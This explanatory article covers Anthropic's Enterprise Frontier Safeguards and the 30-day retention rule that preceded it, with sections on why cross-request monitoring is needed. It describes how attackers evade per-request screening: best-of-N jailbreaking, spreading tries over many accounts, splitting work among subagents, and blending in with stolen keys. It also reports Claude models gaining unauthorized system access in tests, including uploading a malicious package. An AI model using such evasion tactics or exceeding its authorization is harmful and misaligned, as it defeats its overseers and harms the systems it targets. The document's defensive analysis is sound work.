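# Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards: misuse monitoring on data the customer keeps

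## What is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and whom does it concern?

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is a system for detecting misuse of the most capable Claude models. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, built it for businesses that do not want Anthropic to keep their conversations. Prompts (what a user or program sends to Claude) and Claude's responses go into cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated systems analyze many requests together there, and alerts go to the customer's security team. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the systems look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked a customer's credentials. Anthropic announced EFS on 1 September 2026 and released it on 23 November as a public beta, a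 trial version open to eligible customers.

The announcement and the beta each came close to a model release, so their dates are easy to confuse with the release dates. The September announcement accompanied two new models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. The beta opened two weeks after the next pair was released. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and Anthropic lists its article on the beta's opening under 23 November. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, gives the same date for the beta.

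### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic offers its most capable model under two names. Claude Fable is for general use, and Claude Mythos is for organizations that Anthropic has vetted. A Fable and a Mythos with the same number share an underlying model, so Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different protections. Anthropic calls all of them "Mythos-class" models.

The protections mostly concern cybersecurity and biology. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's June announcement of the first pair of models, explains how the protections worked at the time. If a query to Fable 5 touched certain topics, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic tuned this mechanism conservatively, accepting that it would sometimes catch harmless requests. It triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the safeguards in some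 areas and gave the model to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

Access to Mythos has widened since then, but it still requires Anthropic's approval. Organizations that do cybersecurity work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through one of two verification programs. A hospital's billing department would use Fable. A team that looks for vulnerabilities in power-grid software has a reason to apply for Mythos, because Fable's safeguards are likely to interfere with that work.

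Anthropic monitors both, even though Fable has extra safeguards. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes this as a conservative choice. The safeguards let Anthropic release the model widely, but it still wants to look for patterns of misuse. This caution is easy to understand because the two share a model, so anyone who got past Fable's safeguards would have much the same abilities that Anthropic otherwise reserves for organizations it has checked.

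### Covered Models

A Covered Model is one that Anthropic has designated as capable enough to need extra safeguards, data retention among them. In early December 2026 there are six:

- Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5
- Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1
- Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2

The category also includes future models of similar capability if Anthropic designates them. There is no benchmark score or other fixed threshold for designation. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells alongside these models, is not in the category, so a business can use it on the same data terms as before.

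The main consequence of being a Covered Model is that prompts and responses must be retained for 30 days. Anthropic has required this since 9 June 2026 on every platform that offers such a model. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found this 30-day rule hard to accept, and EFS is Anthropic's response.

### How a business reaches Claude

People with a personal subscription use Claude through its app. Businesses can also connect their own software to Claude through Anthropic's API (application programming interface), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. For example, an insurer's claims software might send each incoming letter to Claude and file the summary it returns. Anthropic calls this service the Claude Platform. Customers manage it on a website, the Claude Console, where they can divide their account into workspaces with separate settings.

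Employees can also use Claude directly under Claude Enterprise, a subscription for organizations that includes the chat app. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works with either an API key (a secret code that identifies the paying customer) or a Claude Enterprise account. Many companies get Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft because they already run their systems in those companies' clouds.

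The product names on this last route are confusing. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers both "Claude Platform on AWS" and "Amazon Bedrock", and Google Cloud has one version that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages. The two offerings in each pair differ in which company is the data processor, meaning the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf. Anthropic's *API and data retention* sorts the routes as follows.

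| Route | Data processor |
|---|---|
| Claude API, directly from Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic |

The processor matters because its retention terms and controls apply to the customer's data. A bank that uses Claude through Bedrock has to read Amazon's documentation to learn what happens to its prompts, and under the 30-day rule the retained data stays in Amazon's environment. Anthropic reports that adding another trusted data vendor is a lot of work for large companies, which have to notify all their customers and update contracts. A bank that already trusts Amazon with its records can avoid some of that work by choosing Bedrock.

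EFS has the same split. On Bedrock and the Google-managed version, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the entire data flow stays within its environment (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The beta opened on the Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. In its September announcement, Anthropic had also promised support for Claude Code and Claude Enterprise. When a developer uses Claude Code through Anthropic's API, it follows the data settings of its workspace.

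### Zero data retention

Zero data retention (ZDR) is an arrangement in which the provider does not store prompts or responses after answering. Suppose a law firm sends Claude a draft merger agreement and asks for a list of unusual clauses. Anthropic's servers have to process the agreement to answer, but Anthropic keeps neither the agreement nor the list after sending the list to the firm.

Anthropic must approve the arrangement and enable it separately for each organization, so a second organization under the same account does not get it automatically. The standard Claude Enterprise plan does not include it, and Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, the guide for Claude Code, directs interested companies to the sales team.

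Zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic may keep data where the law requires it, and if its automated safety systems flag a session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the automated filters that sort requests into harmless and suspicious. Some features cannot work without storage. The Files API, for instance, holds uploaded documents until the customer deletes them or they expire. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block such features, so a developer at the law firm could upload the merger agreement as a stored file without noticing that the arrangement doesn't cover it.

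Anthropic has two versions of zero data retention (ZDR) for its API. Under the older version, Legacy ZDR, Anthropic screens requests one at a time and then discards them. Covered Models are available on these terms only if Anthropic expressly authorizes it. Under the newer version, EFS ZDR, the customer stores the conversations instead of Anthropic, so that automated monitoring can analyze them.

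Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises that EFS gives customers complete privacy, the same as a zero-retention policy. That is a fair description for a company that worries about Anthropic holding its data. It fits less well for a company that worries about a record existing at all, because with EFS the customer keeps one. A court could order the company to hand over that record, for example.

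Hospitals and other organizations that handle patient data can also use what Anthropic calls HIPAA readiness, named after the US law on health information. It relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and does not require immediate deletion. An organization that uses it does not also need zero retention.

### Security terms

**Request-level screening** is an automated check of a single prompt and its response, without reference to earlier ones. It can catch a request for Claude to write software that encrypts a hospital's files and demands a ransom, because the request is clearly harmful on its own. Someone using a company's stolen API key is harder to catch because their requests can look ordinary individually, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. EFS adds cross-request monitoring, which analyzes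 many requests together, across sessions, accounts and time.

**A customer-managed key** is an encryption key that the customer controls and can withdraw. Encryption makes a file unreadable to anyone without the key. A cloud provider ordinarily manages the keys to the files it stores. A bank that manages its own key decides which people and programs may decrypt the files, and it can make them unreadable even to the provider by withdrawing the key. One customer statement in Anthropic's announcement, evidently from Wells Fargo, describes logs that stay "in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys".

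**SIEM** (security information and event management) software lets a security team collect and search alerts and logs from across the company, including logins, email, laptops and servers. An alert about odd Claude requests from one employee's account means little alone, but it is more suspicious if someone logged in to that account an hour earlier from a country where the company has no staff. Customers can feed EFS alerts into their SIEM, according to Pogorelec.

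A **Safety Case**, with capitals, is Anthropic's name for such an alert, the record that EFS creates when it detects a possible threat. The name is unfortunate because in engineering, and in most writing on AI safety, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The operator of a nuclear plant might present one to a regulator before starting a reactor, and some researchers want AI developers to do the same before they release a model. A Safety Case in EFS records a suspicion that something is wrong, and a company can receive many of them without anyone having argued that the system is safe.

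### Who is affected

Most people who use Claude will never deal with EFS. Anthropic already retained conversations on the consumer plans (Free, Pro, Max and Ultra), so the 30-day rule changed nothing for their users. It didn't change anything for ordinary business accounts either. A company whose employees use the chat app under Claude Enterprise already had standard retention, and it gets the new models as they come out without configuring anything.

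Enterprise Frontier Safeguards concerns organizations that have a zero-retention arrangement and want to use a Covered Model. Anthropic says they may have this arrangement in Claude Console workspaces, in Claude Code under Claude Enterprise, or on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. A law firm with Legacy ZDR that is content with Opus 5.5 can keep its current arrangement.

Anthropic confirms each organization's eligibility for EFS, and its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the page with the application form, states that applying does not guarantee access. The customers who helped with the design give a fair idea of who wants EFS. Anthropic says there are more than 100 of them, in fields such as banking, healthcare, telecommunications, law and the public sector.

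Some of these customers, such as the data-storage company Snowflake, offer Claude to their own clients. Anthropic is working to support these third-party services where the clients are themselves eligible. EFS also concerns the employees whose prompts it monitors. They should notice no difference in use, since Anthropic says EFS does not change how the model behaves. But their employer may now hold a record of what they typed, which did not have to exist anywhere under Legacy ZDR.

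## Why does catching some misuse require keeping conversations for a time?

Anthropic argues that some kinds of misuse don't show up in any single request. A system that checks each request and then deletes it has nothing to compare the next one with. Anthropic concludes that detecting these kinds of misuse requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time", so that automated systems can connect activity across sessions and accounts. Zero-retention terms already let Anthropic keep a session that its filters flag, but that doesn't help when no session looks bad enough to flag.

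Under zero retention, a customer's software normally sends the full conversation so far with each new message, as Anthropic's API documentation recommends. A filter that checks the twentieth message can therefore also check the previous nineteen, unless the software has trimmed them. But it has no access to earlier sessions, other accounts, or a second agent working on a different part of the same job. The case for monitoring across requests depends on how much misuse is spread over several sessions, accounts or agents.

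### Many tries at one prompt

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer meant it to refuse. In best-of-N jailbreaking, one of Anthropic's examples, an attacker submits the same forbidden question in hundreds of slightly different wordings, because the model may answer one of them.

Suppose that one variation in 200 succeeds and that the tries are independent. Each try then fails with probability 0.995, and *n* tries all fail with probability 0.995^*n*. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^*n*:

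| Number of tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 139 | 50% |
| 500 | 92% |

So a safeguard that works 99.5% of the time will probably fail against someone who tries 500 times.

A monitor that checks only one of these requests will find an oddly worded prompt and, most likely, a refusal, which is weak evidence of misuse. If 1 in 100 ordinary requests ends in a refusal, a company that sends 10,000 requests a day gets 100 refusals a day, and nobody will investigate them all. A monitor that checks all 500 requests together will find nearly the same question repeated, with about 497 refusals where ordinary traffic would produce about five. It can then go back to the two or three attempts that got past the safeguards, which matter most.

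Real tries aren't independent. Suppose this method never works on half of all forbidden questions and works on one try in 100 for the other half. The average success rate is still 1 in 200, but the chance that at least one of 500 tries at a randomly chosen question succeeds falls from 92% to about 50%. But attackers can also learn from their failures, which raises their chances.

Anthropic's testing suggests that persistent automated attacks work well. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, compares an automated attack system with bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. The comparison covered attempts to get past three generations of Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers on eight questions. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours,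 while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

An attacker can also spread the tries across accounts. With ten tries on each of 50 accounts, no account has more than ten refusals, so a monitor has to compare accounts to find the pattern.

### Attacks in harmless-looking pieces

Someone who wants to steal data from a company's databases might ask Claude what software a list of servers runs, then for help with a login script, and later to sort a large file of records by type. IT departments make requests like these every day. The requests look like a break-in only when someone reads them together and notices that the servers belong to somebody else.

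The best-known example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them, using Claude for most of the hands-on work. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and presented each step as a routine technical task. This worked for a while, but the sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

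This campaign fits Anthropic's argument because the individual steps went undetected and the group was caught through its persistence. It doesn't show how much history a monitor needs, since a burst of unusually heavy use can stand out within hours.

The second operation was larger. Anthropic's September threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, GTG-10007, who targeted roughly 50 organizations. The targets included government agencies and organizations in education, retail, energy, technology, healthcare, finance and manufacturing. The group took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic identified two of the operators as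 undergraduates.

The group's activity was hard to detect with a filter that reads one conversation at a time. A lead agent divided the work among many subagents running in parallel, so each subagent's conversation could contain only a small piece of the whole. The operators also saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, which let them resume a campaign where they had left off. Reusing this material could also have exposed them, because a session that opens with a list of targets and stolen passwords gives a filter ample evidence of misuse in a single request.

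Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity, but it does not explain how it first noticed the group. Pogorelec uses the operation to illustrate why EFS looks across requests. The operation illustrates the problem well, but it can't show that stored conversations exposed the group.

Stored conversations also help a company investigate outside tips, which are much less useful once it has deleted the conversations they concern. In another case from the September report, Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization. The tip prompted an internal review, and Anthropic then built automated detections based on the operators' behavior.

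### Stolen keys

Someone who steals an API key can use Claude in the customer's name. According to Anthropic, the thief benefits because the key has resale value, the customer pays for the computing, and the activity appears to be the customer's own.

Misuse of stolen keys can go on for weeks. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing company data and demanding payment, used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that its requests would blend in with the owners' requests.

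The insurer's key from the previous section is normally used to summarize claims letters, perhaps during office hours and from the same few servers. If it is suddenly used at three in the morning to write code for probing a political party's website, a monitor could spot the change by comparing it with a record of normal use. That record need not contain the letters. Similarly, a bank can often spot a stolen card from the place, time and amount of each purchase, without knowing what the thief bought.

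That kind of check is less reliable when the hacktivist blends in. If the hacktivist's requests arrive at ordinary times and in ordinary numbers, only their content may differ. A security company whose staff write code to probe websites would be even harder to protect, because the content could look normal too.

### Agents that go beyond their instructions

An agent can also cause harm when its user has no bad intentions. Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that exploits a software vulnerability to enter an internal database or an outside system without authorization. This can happen even when nothing in the user's prompt looks suspicious.

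Claude models have gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic reported three such incidents on 30 July 2026 and had disclosed a fourth by 9 September. In all four, the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic began an in-depth analysis of the incidents it had reported in July and planned an independent review with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

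These incidents are good evidence that vetting customers and looking for malicious prompts are not enough, but weaker evidence for storing conversations. An agent that breaks into a server may well do so within one session, and its commands appear in its output, where a filter could catch them immediately. Storage helps more when several agents share the work, or when nobody notices the damage until later and someone has to reconstruct what happened.

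### What screening single requests already stops

Some misuse can do its harm in a single answer, such as one that explains a crucial step in making a biological weapon. Finding that answer in a log a week later doesn't undo the disclosure, so a safeguard has to act before the answer reaches the user. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) treats this real-time enforcement separately from the search for new patterns of misuse. The real-time classifiers need no stored history, so they can work even under zero retention.

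Fast attacks also limit what reviewing past conversations can achieve. In one ShinyHunters case, the intruders went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. A monitor that connects events over several days might prevent the next break-in, but it would probably be too late to protect the first victim.

The September report also doesn't directly support the rule, because all the cyber operations in it used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are not Covered Models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos and says safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. (The one misuse case that did involve them was illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers.) The absence of cyber cases is limited evidence that Fable's safeguards are enough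 without retention, because the report ends in August 2026 and Fable 5 came out in June, so attackers had had less than three months with it. A more capable model could also make a successful campaign much more damaging. Monitoring before the first serious case is therefore reasonable as a precaution.

It is also unclear how much misuse can be caught only by monitoring across requests. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the September report gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse Anthropic detects. In a separate analysis, Anthropic counted 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through both automated safeguards and investigations, so we can't tell from the total how many a filter that reads one request at a time would have missed.

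### Why 30 days?

Anthropic has publicly explained why it wants to keep conversations for a time, but not why that time should be 30 days. Help Net Security made this point about the September announcement of EFS, in which Anthropic argues only for a "meaningful" period.

Anthropic may have a fuller analysis internally. According to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic finished an internal report on 29 March 2026 about how new retention policies could improve its safeguards. On 5 May it promised to explain its thinking publicly. The help article that accompanied the 30-day rule in June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, gives the reasons for retention and links to a technical white paper, which it describes as covering the threat model for retained data and the associated privacy controls. Those topics concern protecting the data once Anthropic has it and don't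 determine how long a monitor needs it.

Thirty days is at least a plausible choice. It would cover the three weeks that the ShinyHunters affiliates spent using a stolen key, and roughly all of the hacktivist's campaign. But a monitor can detect a campaign from only part of it. If the attacker with a 1-in-200 chance per try made 20 tries a day, a seven-day window would contain 140 near-identical prompts, which should be plenty for detection.

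A longer window helps against slower attackers. At one try a day, a 30-day window contains only 30 tries, which might not stand out in a large company's traffic. An attacker this slow has a 14% chance of success in a month and needs 139 days to reach a 50% chance. A criminal gang might give up before then, but an intelligence service might not. Choosing a window therefore requires an estimate of how patient attackers are, and Anthropic's published cases are a poor basis for one because they are a selection of the most notable. It is also unclear how well EFS would catch slow attackers, because Anthropic did not give the length of the system's "rolling window" when it announced EFS.

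### Would summaries or metadata do instead?

Metadata is information about a request other than its text, such as the time, the API key, the network address and whether the model refused. It would help a lot in detecting repeated tries and stolen keys. Anthropic already keeps some metadata, since it retains the results of its safety classifiers even under zero retention. Counting refusals for each key would expose a careless best-of-N attack without storing any prompts.

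Metadata is much less useful against an attack split into harmless-looking requests, because if every request passes the classifiers, the metadata contains only harmless results. A monitor needs to know what the requests were about, and a summary could provide that. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes how Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries for signs of trouble across an account. The company uses this method to find behavior that looks harmful only in aggregate, such as automated influence operations. In principle, a provider could summarize each conversation as it happens, delete the text and monitor the summaries.

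This is a serious alternative to keeping full text, but Anthropic's explanations of the 30-day rule don't address it. Anthropic reasons that because checking requests one at a time is weak, prompts and outputs must be retained.

Summaries from Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude, could show that a type of misuse is becoming more common but couldn't identify the account responsible. Clio produces only broad patterns and has minimum group sizes to protect privacy. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that Clio never analyzes a specific customer's behavior.

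Even a summary of each conversation loses details, and whoever writes it can't know which details will matter later. In several influence operations in the September report, the operators reused files of instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, and the repeated wording links those sessions. A summary such as "user asks for a political article in French" would also fit many innocent conversations.

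The full text of a conversation also matters after an alert. Anthropic notes that a human reviewer helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. If a summary leads a bank's security team to suspect an employee, both the team and the employee will want to check what the employee actually wrote.

Summaries wouldn't remove the privacy problem either. A one-line summary of the law firm's draft merger agreement would reveal the secret if it named the two companies.

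## What did the 30-day rule require, and how did it give way to EFS?

An internal report on data retention, which Anthropic finished in late March 2026, led to the 30-day rule. The company marked the report complete on its Frontier Safety Roadmap on 2 April. On 5 May it added that it had begun "a major project" to change retention for certain future models and saw no need to set a public deadline. The rule took effect on 9 June, the day Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out.

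### The terms

The rule covered Fable 5, Mythos 5 and any later model that Anthropic designated. It required every prompt and response to be stored for 30 days, whether or not they looked suspicious. It changed the terms only for organizations with zero retention, and only for these models.

As originally worded, the rule let Anthropic employees read a conversation only after a flag for "potential serious harm" or at the customer's written request. Only a small set of approved reviewers could do this, using software that blocked exporting, copying and downloading. A tamper-proof log recorded each time a reviewer opened a conversation, and reviewers couldn't suppress the entries. Eligible organizations could also add their own encryption keys and "access transparency" logs, which presumably show the customer when someone at Anthropic has read its data.

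Anthropic automatically deleted the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the designated models and their terms, gives the retention period as "at least 30 days". Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* reports that flagged content can be kept for up to two years.

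By July, Anthropic had loosened the wording. A flag became one example of what can lead to human review, and the potential harm no longer had to be serious. Anthropic also removed the sentence about preventing exports and copies, and widened the exception to deletion from data in a safety investigation to any data that its automated systems have flagged. This last change matters most because automated filters also flag harmless text, so Anthropic can keep conversations that no person has judged suspicious. Customers who rely on the help article now have weaker promises than in June, although reviewers may not behave any differently and Anthropic's technical white paper may still contain the stricter limits.

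### Turning retention on

A customer with zero retention had to turn retention on before it could use Fable. On the Claude Platform, an administrator does this for one workspace, and the others keep zero retention. The default workspace always follows the organization's setting, so the customer needs a separate workspace for Fable. Claude Platform on AWS works the same way, and Anthropic holds the retained data on both platforms.

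In Microsoft Foundry, the setting applies to a whole Azure subscription, the unit in which Microsoft bills and manages cloud services. A company with zero retention therefore has to create a second subscription for Covered Models. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the customer enables retention in its own cloud environment, and Anthropic says that the retained data stays in Google's cloud.

Amazon Bedrock customers choose a retention "mode" for an account or a single project. Amazon recommended using dedicated projects for Fable 5 and keeping production work under zero retention, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

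Bedrock's June rules left a gap in what Anthropic could review. If Fable's safeguards declined a request and Opus 4.8 answered it instead, the call to Opus followed Opus's data rules, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Under those rules Anthropic would not receive the answer, so its reviewers might see a suspicious request but not the answer to it. The gap is defensible if Opus 4.8 is too weak to do much damage.

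### Did the data leave Amazon?

In its launch post on 9 June, AWS warned customers that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". They could access Fable 5 only in "provider_data_share" mode. In this mode, according to AWS's documentation from that month, Bedrock shared prompts and responses with Anthropic to be kept for up to 30 days.

Anthropic, however, told customers in a help article that the retained data stayed in their AWS environment, as Chris Farris of Securosis, a security research firm, pointed out in the launch week. Farris suggested that both accounts could be true if Amazon stored the data and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there.

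At the end of July, AWS's *PutAccountDataRetention*, a reference page in its European cloud documentation, still listed the sharing mode as the only one that permitted human review. AWS introduced another mode, "aws_review", with the launch of Fable 5.1 on 1 September. In this mode, Amazon stores the data within its own boundary for up to 30 days, and Amazon's staff do any human review. If the European page was up to date, Amazon changed its terms in August or on 1 September.

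The new mode now applies to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The November edition of AWS's *Data retention* marks the old mode as legacy and notes that Bedrock does not share content with model providers "today". That leaves open whether Bedrock sent Anthropic any prompts over the summer. A company that used Fable 5 on Bedrock before September should assume that Anthropic may have received its prompts.

Because of Amazon's change, a bank on Bedrock doesn't have to approve Anthropic as a new holder of its data. Outsiders may still read the bank's confidential material, though, because Amazon's staff may review traffic that the classifiers flag, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

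### The objections

Farris argued that Bedrock's entire value was its neutral position between companies and model providers. Once Anthropic can read a customer's data, it becomes a sub-processor, a company that receives data from the customer's vendor. The customer then has to amend its data-processing agreements, update its list of sub-processors and re-examine the legal basis for each use. It has to do this even if the data never physically leaves Amazon, because Anthropic can still read it.

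The timing made this harder, because a single command could turn on sharing for a whole account and Amazon hadn't yet published instructions for blocking that command when its launch post went out. Anthropic had disclosed in its roadmap in May that a retention change was coming, but the roadmap didn't specify which models the change would affect, how long data would be stored or when it would start.

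Farris also worried about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. This objection is weaker than it seems for Bedrock customers, because Amazon is an American company too. But the rule did create 30 days of stored conversations that authorities could demand, where zero retention had normally left nothing to hand over. One German user quoted by InfoQ called the rule a "deal breaker" and expected many European companies to agree.

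American hospitals need a signed agreement with any company that handles patient data on their behalf. Another user in the same article had one with Amazon but not with Anthropic. Amazon's September terms presumably solve this problem on Bedrock, since Anthropic no longer receives the data.

Many regulated firms were concerned about who would read their data. Customers told Anthropic that rules tightly restrict who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. Privileged material includes a lawyer's confidential advice to a client, which may lose its protection in court if an outsider reads it. A bank that knows about an unannounced takeover has a similar reason to limit how many people see that information. These firms wanted their own staff, whom they had already trained and cleared, to review anything suspicious.

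Some customers objected to the storage itself. Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, warned professionals to consider the loss of zero retention before giving Fable another sensitive document. Help Net Security concludes that customers objected only to who did the review, not to review itself. That may be true of the large firms that helped design EFS, but it is too broad for all customers.

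The research firm Forrester called the change "a huge adjustment for enterprises". Its *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) says that using these models voids a negotiated zero-retention agreement for that traffic and that "there is no opt-out". However, Amazon's June documentation invited Bedrock customers with compliance needs to apply for zero retention, which Amazon would decide account by account with the model provider. It is unclear whether anyone obtained an exception this way before September.

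Forrester also noted that a company's software suppliers could turn on Fable overnight, before the company had assessed it. A law firm that didn't use Fable itself could still have its documents stored for 30 days if its document-search supplier switched to the model. Forrester advised companies to put suppliers that use Fable through stricter risk assessments and to write AI and data obligations into their contracts.

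Forrester also noted that the 30-day window "lines up" with a White House order on AI and inferred, less convincingly, that safety monitoring and government visibility had become "adjacent concepts". By Forrester's description, the order sets up a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government before release, which doesn't imply that the government would get customers' conversations.

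### Did Anthropic lose business?

Microsoft is the clearest case of a company hesitating over the rule. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on 10 June that Microsoft was limiting employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers evaluated the retention terms. According to Windows Central, Microsoft feared that staff would accidentally share customer data or company information, which a rival could then see during an investigation. Microsoft offered the same model to its customers through Foundry.

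The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests for AI, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Those tests are only useful while their questions stay secret, and running them would have left a copy with Anthropic. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this case and also reports, without giving figures, that many businesses declined to use Fable 5.

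Willing (2026) goes further in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* and overstates the legal obstacle, writing that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The GDPR lets a company have a vendor store personal data if the company has a legal basis and a suitable contract, which is why Farris's list consisted mostly of paperwork. The rule probably made Fable slow and risky for many firms to approve, but only some had obligations that ruled it out.

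None of this is an estimate of lost revenue. Early sales figures would be hard to interpret anyway, because Fable 5 was unavailable for much of its first month. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic withdrew the model on 12 June to comply with a US export-control directive and restored it on 1 July. The retention rule was still in force when the model returned.

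In an August risk report, quoted in DeepLearning.AI's article, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule. It added that the rule could hurt its business if rivals didn't adopt something similar. Some of the business it lost was probably within companies that were already customers. One firm told Anthropic that EFS would let it use AI in regulated parts of its business where it previously couldn't.

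### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic replied that it had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission "and never will", and that it had not adopted the rule in order to do so. It had also promised in June to use the retained data only for safety, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

This assurance is important, but most of the objections above were about Anthropic holding the data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that a promise not to train on a regulated firm's data is different from a promise not to hold it. Even if Anthropic never trains on the stored conversations, a thief could steal them or a court could demand them.

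The original help article also carried supportive statements from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data-analysis company, and Stripe, a payments company. Stripe's security chief wrote that Anthropic was "setting a strong standard" through its transparency about data handling. By September Stripe was endorsing EFS because it would keep the conversation logs in Stripe's own AWS environment. The statements are compatible, but the second makes the first look like weak evidence that Stripe was content to have Anthropic hold its data.

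### Designing the replacement

Anthropic had started work on an alternative well before it announced one. Deborah Sophia of Reuters reported on 20 August, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic had been working on the changes for months and was coordinating with over 100 customers, including the software company Salesforce. The source expected the storage period to stay at 30 days, with the data in the customer's own cloud. Bloomberg had reported the story first, earlier that day.

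Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a competing system that OpenAI had announced one day before, so some coverage presented EFS as a response to OpenAI. If Reuters' source is right, the project was older, though competition may have affected the timing and urgency of the announcement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, previewed the system on CNBC in the last week of August. Kate Jensen, its head of Americas, later told CNBC that the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on the alternative.

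The Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC) was one of the groups that took part. Its members include the chief information security officers of the largest US banks. Anthropic's announcement lists Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Eight ARC members worked on the design, according to a statement that Help Net Security attributes to Scott DePasquale, the center's president. They defined who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can access, and when a person may look at the data.

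Anthropic does not identify the eight, so membership alone doesn't show that a bank helped. Wells Fargo clearly did, since Munish Kumar Sharma, its chief information security officer, who made the statement about "Wells-managed keys", wrote that the bank had helped shape the safeguards. Beyond ARC, Anthropic worked with leaders at Comcast, KPMG, Mastercard, Salesforce and Visa. It says it also spoke with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important, meaning that the bank's failure could endanger the financial system.

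The design addresses the complaints about new vendors and outside reviewers. Anthropic gave up custody of the data but kept its main requirement, that automated systems be able to compare requests over time. As The Stack noted, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, so Willing is only partly right to call the change a reversal.

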